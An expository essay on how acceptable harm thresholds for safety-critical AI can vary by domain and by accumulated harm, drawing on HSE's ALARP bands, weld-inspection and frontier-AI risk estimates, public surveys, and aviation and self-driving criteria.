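# Acceptable harm thresholds for safety-critical AI: variation by domain and by accumulated harm

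## What an acceptable harm threshold is

An acceptable harm threshold is the highest expected harm per unit of exposure at which a system may operate, so a lower threshold is stricter. Regulators in nuclear power, chemicals and aviation have used such limits for decades, because engineers cannot eliminate the risk of an accident and someone has to decide how much risk is too much. The same decision now arises for safety-critical AI, meaning AI whose errors can kill or injure, such as software that drives a car or reads a medical scan. A system whose expected harm exceeds the threshold stays off the market, operates under restrictions or stops operating.

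The threshold can start lower in domains where errors do more damage, and it can fall further as harm accumulates. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm through the use of AI. Habli regards deciding what is unacceptable as a social judgement, which nobody can make without knowing to whom the risk is unacceptable and given what else. A threshold expresses that judgement as a number, which means little without clear units.

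### Harm, exposure and rate

Engineers traditionally defined harm as damage to people's bodies and then to property, and later added psychological and environmental damage. Some writers on AI would add discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy. Thresholds are mostly expressed in deaths and injuries, which are easier to count. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a hazard as something's potential to cause harm, and risk as the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something of value in a specified way.

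Adding up different kinds of harm requires severity weights, which convert them into one unit. If a death counts as 1 and a serious injury as 0.1, ten serious injuries equal one death. There is no agreed table of weights, as HSE acknowledged in 2001, giving the example of comparing a child's death with an elderly person's. For cost-benefit analysis, HSE instead valued preventing a death at about £1 million, and at twice that if the cause was cancer, which amounts to giving cancer deaths a weight of two. The £1 million figure restates a finding that an average person would pay around £10 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and is not the price of a life. Anyone who adds different harms together is choosing weights, even if they count every incident equally.

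Exposure, written n, is the number of occasions on which the system could cause harm. The choice of unit affects how risks compare. HSE lists one road injury per 1.43 million kilometres and one rail injury per 1.53 million passenger journeys. A train journey usually covers many kilometres, so rail is much safer per kilometre despite the similar figures.

If a system causes 2 serious harms per million uses and each harm has a weight of 1, its harm rate is 2 per million uses. Its cumulative harm, H, is the weighted harm it has caused since a stated starting point. Expected H grows with use even if the system remains equally safe. After 10,000 uses, the expected total is 0.02, and there is a 98% chance that nobody has suffered serious harm. After 100 million uses, the expected total is 200, give or take about 28 for chance.

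### Limits that are easy to confuse

Suppose a system causes 2 serious harms per million uses and the threshold is 5 per million. The system passes at any volume of use, because meeting a rate limit depends only on the system's rate of harm. If the limit is instead a total, or harm budget, of 50 serious harms a year, the volume of use also matters. At 10,000 uses a year, the system will almost certainly never come near the limit. At 100 million a year, it will use up the budget after about 25 million uses, or roughly three months.

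Either kind of limit also needs a scope. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a limit should be lower if it covers a shorter period or fewer kinds of accident, because it then covers less of the total risk. US regulators of rocket launches replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic release and blast with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The new limit is about as strict as the old ones, which added up to 90 in a million.

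The risk to each user can stay the same while the expected number of people harmed grows with the number of users. Suppose a system carries a 1 in 500,000 risk of serious harm per use, and each user relies on it 100 times a year. Each user then faces a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000. The expected number of victims per year is 0.02 among a hundred users and 200 among a million.

HSE considers both, and accepts that a low average risk to each person can still add up to a total that society will not tolerate. Its numerical criterion for societal risk is narrower, and treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. That criterion does not cover two hundred injuries in two hundred places, because they are not one event. A limit on individual risk does not cover them either, but a limit on cumulative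 harm would.

Another weakness of limits on individual risk is that an employer could meet one by replacing the exposed workers every few months. This would keep each person's risk low without reducing the total number of injuries. HSE prevents this by assessing the risk to a "hypothetical person" with a fixed pattern of exposure, regardless of who holds the job.

An absolute limit doesn't depend on what would happen without the system. A relative limit compares the system with a comparator, which is whatever would do the task instead, usually a human or an older system. If the system causes 2 serious harms per million tasks, it will cause 200 over 100 million tasks. That is 100 fewer than human workers would cause at a rate of 3 per million, but 100 more than they would cause at 1 per million. The system meets the absolute limit of 5 per million in both cases. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*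 (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) argues for weighing a new model against existing practice because existing practice also carries risk.

When a threshold is set relative to a baseline, the hard part is choosing the baseline. Habli warns that clinicians' past performance may be a poor benchmark for clinical AI in situations those clinicians never faced. For the most capable general-purpose models, Koessler and colleagues find it unclear whether the baseline should be a world with or without current AI systems. If companies may also include the systems they expect competitors to release, each can behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit on added risk should use absolute numbers, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

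Finally, expected harm is estimated before deployment and observed harm is counted afterward, but early counts are very weak evidence of the true rate. A system that caused 200 serious harms per million uses, a hundred times the rate in the example, would still have about a 13% chance of causing none in its first 10,000 uses. The count would be informative by 100 million uses, but the people counted would already have been hurt.

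### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Companies that build frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, have mostly set capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold calls for extra safety measures once a model can do something specific, such as give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues treat capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, since the danger also depends on how many malicious people have access to the model and how well prepared society is. The computing power used to train a model is an even cruder proxy. The EU's AI Act uses it as a first filter, set at 10^25 operations.

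Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds because one unit, such as expected deaths, can cover both cyberattacks and pathogens, and because a company that fixes its limit in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and a company that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to work out which model capabilities would make the risk too high, and base most decisions on those capabilities.

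The threshold τ (tau) is a risk threshold in this sense. The objection is weaker for a narrow system with a long record of use, because its harm rate is measurable.

### The British three-band scheme

HSE's 2001 document contains the best-known worked-out set of risk thresholds. HSE first published the approach in 1988 for nuclear power stations and later extended it to other hazards. It sorts risks into three bands, with these guideline figures for the risk of death to one person in a year:

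| Band | Yearly risk of death | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, or stop |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Show, for the particular case, that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Follow up-to-date codes and good practice |

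The right-hand column follows HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, such as large chemical plants. HSE stresses that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable", because people put up with a tolerable risk to get a benefit and expect someone to keep it under control.

ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", goes back to a 1949 court case, Edwards v. The National Coal Board. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An operator may decline a safety measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a measure costs £3 million and would prevent one death, which HSE valued at £1 million. The cost is three times the benefit, but that ratio alone does not decide whether the operator may decline the measure. HSE sets no fixed multiple and judges each case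 on its circumstances, with a deliberate bias towards safety. It does not consider whether the operator can afford the measure. Koessler and colleagues report that critics find the principle vague and blame it for excessive caution.

The example system can fall into any of the bands, depending on how often a person encounters it. Suppose one in ten of its serious harms is a death, which gives 0.2 deaths per million uses. A member of the public who encounters the system four times a year has an annual risk of death of 0.8 in a million, which is broadly acceptable. At 100 times a year the risk is 1 in 50,000, and the operator has to show that it is ALARP. At 1,000 times a year the risk is 1 in 5,000, which is unacceptable for a member of the public but still tolerable for a worker.

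HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite" in practice. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death in British construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. Whether a risk is tolerable therefore usually depends on the ALARP test in the middle band. HSE describes the figures as guidelines to be used with common sense, but industry has relied on them heavily. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes the 2001 document as widely used. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and moving the three-band framework to new web pages, but it did not intend to change its principles.

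The bands rest on two moral ideas. The upper limit is based on equity, meaning that everyone has a claim to some minimum of protection, whatever the benefits to others. Below that limit, the reasoning is mostly utilitarian, weighing costs against lives. A threshold for AI can use either idea.

### The general form

One formula covers both ways of varying a threshold:

τ = τ_d × f(H, n)

Here τ_d is the starting threshold for the domain, in weighted harms per use, and f is a factor that starts at 1 and can fall as low as 0, but never rise, as cumulative harm H or exposure n grows. If f stays at 1, the threshold is fixed, like HSE's annual figures, which do not shrink as deaths add up.

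Setting a separate threshold τ_d for each domain has precedent. When other industries adopted nuclear power's approach, HSE wrote that this did not mean applying precisely the same limits to every risk, because hazards differ between industries and people accept some more readily than others.

The factor f is the less familiar part of the threshold. If τ_d is 5 per million, the example system, at 2 per million, passes as long as f is at least 0.4. If a rule then lowers f to 0.3 once H passes 50, the threshold falls to 1.5 per million and the system fails after about 25 million uses, even though its harm rate hasn't changed. A copy that stops at 10,000 uses would almost certainly never trigger the rule.

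If f depends on n, the threshold tightens with use even if no one has been harmed, but if f depends on H, it tightens only after people have been harmed. A harm budget is an extreme case of dependence on H, in which f stays at 1 until H reaches the budget and then drops to 0, whereas exponential decay lowers f gradually.

### Where gates act

A safety gate is a check that compares estimated harm with the threshold and then allows, restricts or blocks an action. The most familiar gate comes before release. The company estimates the risk and compares it with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates again. For some high-hazard work, HSE controls this gate, and the operator may not start without its consent. For a new system, H and n are both zero, so f is 1 and only the domain threshold applies. For an update to a system already in service, someone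 has to decide whether H and n return to zero.

Another kind of gate acts before each action. The model gives the action a risk score, and if the score is above a cut-off, called the gate setting, the gate blocks the action or passes it to a human. Lowering the cut-off stops more of the harmful actions but also more of the harmless ones. The operator chooses the cut-off so that the harm from actions that still get through stays within τ.

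Di Francesco and colleagues studied a gate of this type for X-ray images of welds. They trained an image classifier and compared three schemes: a human inspects every image, the model decides alone, or the model decides but sends a weld to the inspector whenever it predicts one of the two more serious defects, cracking or lack of penetration. They assumed a perfect inspector, to give the model the hardest possible comparator. Even so, the mixed scheme performed best when sound welds made up more than 82.4% of the total if porosity was the only defect, or more than 87.2% if every defect was a crack. In the test data, however, the model classified 2 of 64 cracked welds as having no anomaly, so the mixed scheme would not have sent them to the inspector.

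A fleet-wide gate covers every copy of the system in service and is the only gate that can enforce a limit on cumulative harm. If the 100 million uses are spread over 1,000 hospitals, each has 100,000 uses and an expected 0.2 serious harms. Most hospitals will see none and have no reason to worry, while the fleet has caused about 200. A fleet-wide count can also detect change. Di Francesco and colleagues note that a model's operating conditions can drift until the original risk assessment no longer holds, so somebody has to keep monitoring the model and reassess the risk. Once work is under way, a regulator such as HSE can inspect, serve notices and prosecute.

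## Why some domains are held to lower thresholds

The usual argument for a lower threshold in medicine or transport has three premises. The first is that errors there do more damage, and the damage is harder to undo. The second is that the people hurt often never agreed to the risk or gain nothing from the system. The third is that they can't easily detect or avoid an error. Proponents conclude that society should tolerate less harm per use from software that doses drugs than from software that recommends films.

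The premise about severity holds on average, but severity varies widely within a domain. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (2023), Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues describe an algorithm at their Copenhagen hospital that diagnoses knee osteoarthritis from X-rays and misclassified its first patient. Such an error can lead to the wrong treatment or an unnecessary scan, but it doesn't threaten anyone's life.

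The premise about consent fits pedestrians better than patients. Pedestrians never agree to share the street with a self-driving car and may gain nothing from it. Patients usually agree to treatment and receive the benefit themselves, although they may not know that software helped read their scan.

There is better evidence that people can't detect errors. Even professionals struggle to tell good machine advice from bad, and patients have even less chance of spotting a mistake. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images and then saw an AI system's recommendation. When it differed from their own diagnosis, they accepted it in 79.2% of 499 cases. The advice helped overall, since clinicians corrected 384 errors and gave up only 46 correct diagnoses across 1,300 assessments. But when they rejected the advice, their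 final diagnosis was right in only 33 of 104 cases. A simulation, *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, predicts that experience makes little difference. If the system errs in 10% of cases, the predicted error rate on complex tasks is 9% for clinicians with no experience and 8% for those with ten years of it.

### Hard cases

A hospital scheduling tool is classed as medical, but most of its errors only waste somebody's afternoon, so an error limit suited to drug dosing would block a useful tool for little gain. If the tool drops an urgent cancer referral, however, the patient may lose months and has no way to notice that a letter is missing. The argument for a lower threshold in medicine therefore applies to only a small share of the tool's decisions.

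A general chatbot that gives dosing advice isn't sold as a medical product, but an overdose on its advice is as deadly as one caused by hospital software. Lack of consent is a weaker objection here because the user chose to ask and hopes to benefit, unless the dose is for a child. However, the user would struggle to recognise a wrong dose, and no pharmacist checks it. If the strict limit covers only products sold as medical, the chatbot's advice gets a looser limit despite having fewer checks.

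The hardest case is a patient with no other treatment. Suppose 90 of every 100 people with some disease die within a year if untreated. With a new treatment planned by an AI system, 60 of 100 die, 5 of them because of planning errors. Those errors cause 50,000 deaths per million uses, ten thousand times a threshold of 5 per million, but without the system 30 more of every 100 patients would die. The errors are severe, irreversible and invisible to the patient, but a lower threshold would still be a mistake because these patients would probably consent, they receive the benefit themselves, and going untreated is far worse.

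### Counting severity twice

If a threshold limits severity-weighted harm, the severity of a domain's errors is a poor reason to lower it, because the harm measure already includes severity. A regulator who lowers the threshold τ for medicine because medical errors are severe counts severity twice.

Suppose every system has a limit of 5 weighted harms per million uses, using the earlier weights of 1 for a death and 0.1 for a serious injury. A recipe assistant causes 40 serious injuries per million uses, through burns and food poisoning. A hospital dosing system causes 4 deaths per million uses. Both score 4 and pass. Under these weights, the dosing system is already held to a stricter standard, because the limit allows 50 serious injuries but only 5 deaths.

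If a regulator lowers the medical threshold to 1, the dosing system fails. One death is then enough to reach the medical limit, while reaching the limit in other domains takes 50 serious injuries, even though the weights treat a death as equal to ten. Suppose engineers can prevent either 3 deaths per million uses of the dosing system or all 40 injuries from the recipe assistant, but not both. Under the lower threshold, they must fix the dosing system, which prevents 3 weighted harms instead of 4. A regulator who believes that a death is as bad as 50 serious injuries should change the weight instead, so that it also applies to deaths caused by the recipe assistant, such as from bad advice about wild mushrooms.

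The objection that stricter limits count severity twice doesn't apply to limits on errors. A 1% error rate in dosing is far worse than a 1% error rate in film recommendations, so a stricter error limit for dosing counts severity only once. Errors that are hard to detect also justify a lower error limit, because users catch fewer of them in time. They don't justify a lower harm limit, because harm figures already exclude the errors that users catch in time.

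Severity weights based on injury alone leave out consent, distribution, uncertainty and trust, so the objection doesn't rule these out as reasons for lower thresholds. Two people with the same broken leg have the same severity weight, even if one chose to ride in the self-driving car and the other was crossing the road. Consent therefore supports a lower limit on harm to bystanders, but not for transport as a whole, because that domain also includes passengers.

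An average harm rate can hide a group that faces much higher risk. A system that averages 2 serious harms per million uses might cause 20 per million for one patient in ten and none for everyone else. The principle of equity behind HSE's upper limit supports a separate limit for the group at highest risk.

Uncertainty about the harm rate is a reason to set a lower threshold, because the true rate may be higher than the estimate. A system with an estimated rate of 2 per million would pass a limit of 5 per million, but if the estimate is too low by a factor of five, the true rate is 10, twice the limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends margins of safety for this reason. The case for a margin is stronger when the harm is irreversible, because nobody can undo the deaths that reveal a bad estimate. But the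 margin should shrink as evidence comes in, and much of it is unnecessary if the estimate is already an average that accounts for the possible higher rates.

Trust matters if one death caused by a machine drives people away from other systems that would have saved them. The first death then leads to others, which its severity weight doesn't include. The size of this effect depends on how people actually react.

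A regulator could account for any of these reasons in the weights instead of the threshold, as HSE did for deaths from cancer. Counting a reason in both would repeat the original mistake.

### Deriving limits for a weld inspector

The weld-inspection study by Di Francesco and colleagues shows how a single measure of expected harm can produce different error limits. For each kind of defect, they multiply the probability of each model output by the cost of acting on it, and add up the results. An inspector costs £350 per X-ray. If nobody repairs a weld that lacks penetration (the weld metal doesn't reach through the joint), the resulting failure costs about £97,500 on average under their assumptions. An unrepaired crack costs half as much, and unrepaired porosity costs a tenth as much.

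From those costs one can work out the highest miss rate at which the model alone is no more expensive than a perfect inspector, leaving aside cases where it confuses one defect with another:

| Defect | Average cost of a miss | Highest acceptable miss rate | Misses in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porosity | £9,750 | 3.8% | 7 of 45 |
| Cracking | £48,750 | 0.7% | 2 of 64 |
| Lack of penetration | £97,500 | 0.4% | 0 of 60 |

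The acceptable miss rate varies tenfold within one tool, entirely because the cost of a miss varies. In each row, the model may add at most £350 of expected cost per weld, the price of the inspector it replaces. The cost of a miss already accounts for severity, so safety-critical welding does not need a separate rule.

Uncertainty also raises the model's expected cost in the bottom row. The model missed none of the 60 cases of lack of penetration, but 60 tests can't rule out a miss rate of 1% or 2%. Di Francesco and colleagues initially assume that all patterns of error are equally likely, which still leaves an expected miss rate of 1 in 64 after 60 successes. At £97,500 per miss, that adds about £1,500 per weld. Using the model alone then costs £4,502 on average for such a weld, against £3,350 for the inspector. A less pessimistic starting assumption could reverse the result.

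More testing is therefore worth paying for. They calculate that for 100 X-rays showing lack of penetration, perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth up to £5,107. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because no plausible result would change which method is cheapest. They consider the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) once further testing would cost more than it is worth. This is laxer than HSE's test, under which the cost must be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

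### Deriving limits for frontier AI

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected annual harm from attacks by multiplying the number attempted each year by the probability that an attack succeeds and the harm per success. The harm due to misuse of frontier AI is this total with AI minus the total without it.

The estimate for ransomware and similar attacks on large companies assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI. Half succeed, each causing $4 million in harm, for a total of $100 billion. It also assumes that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, adds 5,000 attempts, of which 60% succeed, causing another $12 billion in harm. Across ten kinds of cyberattack, the estimated extra harm is $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model through an ordinary online interface.

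An exposure multiplier then adjusts the figure for who can access the model. It is 1 for public online access and 2 for open weights, which anyone can download and modify. For access restricted to vetted customers, it ranges from 0.001 for low-skilled attackers to 0.09 for state-backed ones, who can more easily pose as legitimate customers. Vetting cuts the extra harm to $0.32 billion. To keep the extra harm below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

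The method is clear, but its numbers are poorly supported. Anterola and colleagues describe the multipliers as their own uncited priors. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that the total would match a $500 billion estimate for all cybercrime (90% confidence interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). They also don't count the ways AI helps defenders. The $1 billion limit comes from California's SB 53 law, which applies it to a single incident, not a yearly total.

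Anterola and colleagues measure hacking ability with a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. By their figures, a model that never completes the attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm, nearly three-quarters of the total for Mythos Preview, so the estimate can't show at what level of ability to set the threshold. They propose extra safeguards once a model completes the attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, and they acknowledge that this rule doesn't depend on the dollar figures.

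In biology, Anterola and colleagues found that the evidence doesn't support any quantitative floor. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened, so nobody can observe how many people try, how often they succeed or how much harm a successful attack does. Nobody can check estimates against outcomes either. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of passing each one. Existing tests mostly cover the early stages, which depend on information. A large gain in those stages may add little to the overall risk while the physical stages still stop most attackers.

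They do specify that a floor would require an estimated rise in the chance of success above a preset ratio, such as two, driven by the stages of acquisition, formulation and delivery. Nobody has yet produced the estimates for those stages. So for biological weapons, where the worst case is extremely severe, severity can't yet be translated into a numerical threshold. Caution has to be justified by uncertainty instead, and the same lack of data makes it hard to say how large a margin of safety should be.

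### The domain label or the individual decision

The weld figures support setting limits for individual decisions, because the acceptable miss rate depends on what happens after a miss. *Paper to Pixels* gives a medical example, software that scores pen-and-paper tests for unilateral neglect, a condition in which patients fail to notice things on one side. By a strict standard, its accuracy was as low as 74.55% on one subtest. But many of the errors were too small to matter, and only seven patients were misdiagnosed because of one, so diagnostic accuracy was 93.07%. Whether the software is acceptable could therefore depend on whether the limit applies to scoring errors or to wrong diagnoses. *Paper to Pixels* cites a framework by Cabitza and colleagues that sets the minimum accuracy of medical AI by how critical the task is, how well humans do it and how much error clinical practice can absorb.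 All of these can differ between two tools in the same hospital.

A label is easier to apply, though. An official can see that a product is for hospitals without tracing the consequences of each output, and a company can't easily dispute the classification. If limits apply to individual decisions instead, companies have a reason to describe their software as merely supporting a human who makes the real decision. Use can also change after approval. The Copenhagen knee algorithm was meant to assist clinicians, but Lenskjold and colleagues used it to sort patients without immediate supervision, with staff reading the X-rays later. This made the decision it controlled more consequential, although the software and its label hadn't changed.

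It makes sense to use a system's domain label to decide whether it needs an assessment, and the consequences of each decision it makes to set the harm limit. A medical scheduling tool would then face a strict limit on urgent referrals and a loose one on routine appointments. A chatbot not labelled medical would still go unassessed, unless giving dosing advice triggered an assessment regardless of the label.

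### How safe people want AI to be

The best-known surveys concern self-driving cars. Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (2019), and Liu, Wang and Vincent surveyed 549 in South Korea for *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. Each person rated how acceptable they found a list of accident rates, such as one death a year per 10,000 people. Some judged human-driven cars and others self-driving ones. For the same share of people to accept the risk of death, self-driving cars had to be 4.7 times as safe as human-driven cars in China and 5.5 times as safe in South Korea. For the risk of injury, they had to be 2.4 and 4.0 times as safe, respectively.

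These ratios are more believable than the absolute answers. Half of the Korean respondents accepted a risk of death from human drivers that was only about an eighth of the actual risk on Korean roads. In China, the accepted risk was about a ninetieth of the actual risk. Taken literally, these answers imply that human driving should be banned in both countries. In HSE's terms, people tolerate risks that they don't call acceptable.

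To find the cause, Liu and colleagues also asked 292 Chinese and 273 Korean students to imagine a taxi as safe as the average human driver. The students found the risk less acceptable if the taxi drove itself, and lower trust, not greater fear, accounted for the difference. Another 120 Koreans imagined a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver, and accepted its risk about as readily as the earlier group had accepted a human driver's. This is consistent with a multiple of four or five but doesn't confirm it, because nobody tested a taxi two or three times as safe.

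Overconfidence may also play a part. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Nees that most people rate their own driving as above average, so a car that beats the average driver won't seem safer to them. The same review cites Hulse and colleagues, who found in 2018 that pedestrians and cyclists view automated cars more favourably than regular drivers do. This counts against the argument from consent, because pedestrians and cyclists, whom human drivers already endanger, can't opt out of the risk yet seem readier to accept it.

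In medicine the gap looks smaller. Lenskjold and colleagues asked 44 members of their radiology department what error rates they would accept from humans and AI when reporting on knee osteoarthritis. On average, they accepted 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI, which is about 40% lower. In earlier tests, humans had erred in 10–14% of cases and the algorithm in 13%. The poll was informal, conducted by phone at a morning meeting after the algorithm's embarrassing start, and everyone answered the question about humans first. Some specialists want a stricter standard. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of the Australian dermatologists surveyed wanted AI to match the best-performing dermatologist before it is used to support diagnosis.

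Patients hold mixed views of medical AI. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much readier to forgive a radiologist than an AI system for missing a cancer. Two of them pointed out that a faulty system can repeat the same mistake across many patients, while one radiologist misses a few. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 62.8% of 524 US adults placed the most trust in a doctor who diagnosed without AI. Yet in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 62.0% of 12,652 patients felt positive about facilities that use AI to assist diagnosis. These two results don't necessarily conflict, since people can trust a doctor most and still welcome some help from AI.

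People also have low tolerance for algorithmic errors outside medicine and transport. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* draws on a representative survey of 3,086 people in Germany, which also covered predictions of reoffending. Respondents thought the algorithms made fewer errors than they do, and would accept even fewer than that. If people are this strict about credit scores, their strictness about medical scans is weak evidence that medicine needs a special limit.

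### Whether public demands should bind regulators

Liu and colleagues argue that a law allowing self-driving cars on the road once they are as safe as human drivers would erode support for the technology. People judge a crash more harshly when a self-driving car is involved, so early deaths could put many of them off. They also cite opposing evidence from a 2017 study by Kalra and Groves, which compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 years and, in some scenarios, more than half a million over 30. With a delay, the cars would also gain less of the road experience that would make them safer.

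The disagreement depends largely on how strongly people would react to early crashes. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, and a car twice as safe is ready now. If everyone used it, it would save 500 lives a year, or 5,000 over ten years. Waiting five years for a car five times as safe would save 800 a year for the remaining five, or 4,000. Admitting the early car saves more lives only if use stays above 80% despite the crashes. The comparison favours waiting because it assumes that the early car never improves. A survey about imaginary taxis can't show how far use would fall.

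Liu and colleagues sketch three bands like HSE's. Cars no safer than human drivers would be unacceptable, and being four or five times as safe could be a boundary of the tolerable region. They say the scheme is not for immediate regulatory use, and they regard the choice of an acceptable level as political. Lenskjold and colleagues doubt that AI must always make fewer errors than humans, especially where it would relieve an understaffed department.

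The limits people demand in surveys are better evidence about trust than about where the limit should be, and a stricter limit is only one way to earn trust. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients ranked ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. They cared most about the error rate and whether the result was checked. Whether a human or an AI system made the decision mattered much less, and whether a human or an AI system did the checking made almost no difference. For these patients, a second check might increase trust more than requiring AI to have a lower error rate than humans.

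## Thresholds in use for aircraft and automated vehicles

Aviation regulators limit how often each kind of failure may happen, and the limits get stricter as the consequences get worse. Regulators of automated driving mostly compare the vehicle with a human driver, but they disagree about what kind of driver to use for the comparison.

### Failure probabilities for aircraft

Before a large airliner can enter service, its manufacturer lists the ways its systems could fail, such as a loss of all hydraulic power, and sorts these "failure conditions" by their effect. Under AMC 25.1309, the European guidance on certifying large aeroplanes, each class has a maximum average probability per flight hour:

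| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

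If one failure condition adds the same expected harm in every class, these limits imply that a catastrophe is a million times as severe as a minor failure.

Regulators derived the limit for catastrophic failures from the accident record. At the time, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all of an aircraft's systems together could cause at most one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. But a manufacturer can't check a design against that total until it has analysed every system. Regulators therefore assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, a figure the guidance describes as arbitrary, and divided the total equally among them. This gave each condition a limit of one per billion flight hours.

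The assumption matters because a limit on each failure condition controls the total risk only if the number of conditions is no higher than assumed. Suppose an airliner model has 1,000 aircraft in service, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time. With 100 such conditions, about nine accidents would be expected, and with 300, about 27, even though every condition meets its limit.

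Regulators add a rule that no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers therefore duplicate critical parts. If two independent parts each fail once per 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. Regulators also use hourly probabilities to decide how long an airline may keep flying an aircraft with a known defect.

### Learned components in aircraft

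This arithmetic suits parts that wear out or break at random, because engineers can measure how often they fail. Software doesn't wear out, and a faulty program gives the same wrong answer whenever the same conditions arise. Regulators therefore require stricter development methods for conventional software whose failure would be worse, rather than asking for a failure probability. At the strictest levels, the manufacturer has to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

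A learned component, such as a neural network that finds the runway in camera images, doesn't fit this method. Its behaviour comes from training examples, and nobody can identify the part of the network that carries out a particular requirement.

Test results don't translate into a probability per flight hour either. Suppose the network misses the runway in 1 of every million test images, and the camera takes ten images a second. If the misses are scattered at random, the network misses one image about every 28 hours and finds the runway again a tenth of a second later. If the misses all come from low sun on a wet runway, the network may fail for an entire approach, even though its test score is the same. A duplicate network wouldn't help, because it would fail on the same images. No feasible amount of testing could confirm a rate of 1 in a billion.

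The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, asks instead for evidence that the component works safely and reliably within a declared set of operating conditions. For the runway detector, the manufacturer would have to state which airports, weather and lighting the detector covers. The manufacturer would also have to control how it collects, selects and labels the training images, and show that the images represent those conditions. EASA also expects robustness tests, control over changes to the model, performance monitoring, and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment.

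Because of that link, the probability limits can still apply to the aircraft even though nobody assigns one to the network. One solution is to pair the network with a conventional check, such as a comparison with satellite positioning. If the network gives a dangerously wrong position once in 10,000 hours and the check misses 1 in 100,000 of those errors, a dangerous error goes undetected once in a billion hours. This works only if the check doesn't tend to fail in the same conditions as the network.

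EASA is still turning its approach into rules. Its plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is based on a concept paper on machine learning that covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not fully autonomous ones. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on detailed specifications, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*).

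### Competing criteria for automated driving

Positive risk balance became influential through a German government ethics commission in 2017. The commission held that an automated vehicle should not be licensed unless it is expected to bring at least "a diminution in harm compared with human driving". *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) defines the criterion more loosely, as being no less safe than a human driver. A vehicle exactly as safe as human drivers would meet this definition but not the commission's.

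Absence of unreasonable risk is harder to define because its meaning varies by jurisdiction. The United States applies it mainly through recalls for specific defects. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, points out that a car model can crash more often than any other and stay on sale if nobody can identify a defect that explains why. In his example, a fleet that drives like an average 18-year-old might have no single defect that a recall could fix, but it could make the roads more dangerous if it replaced most other drivers.

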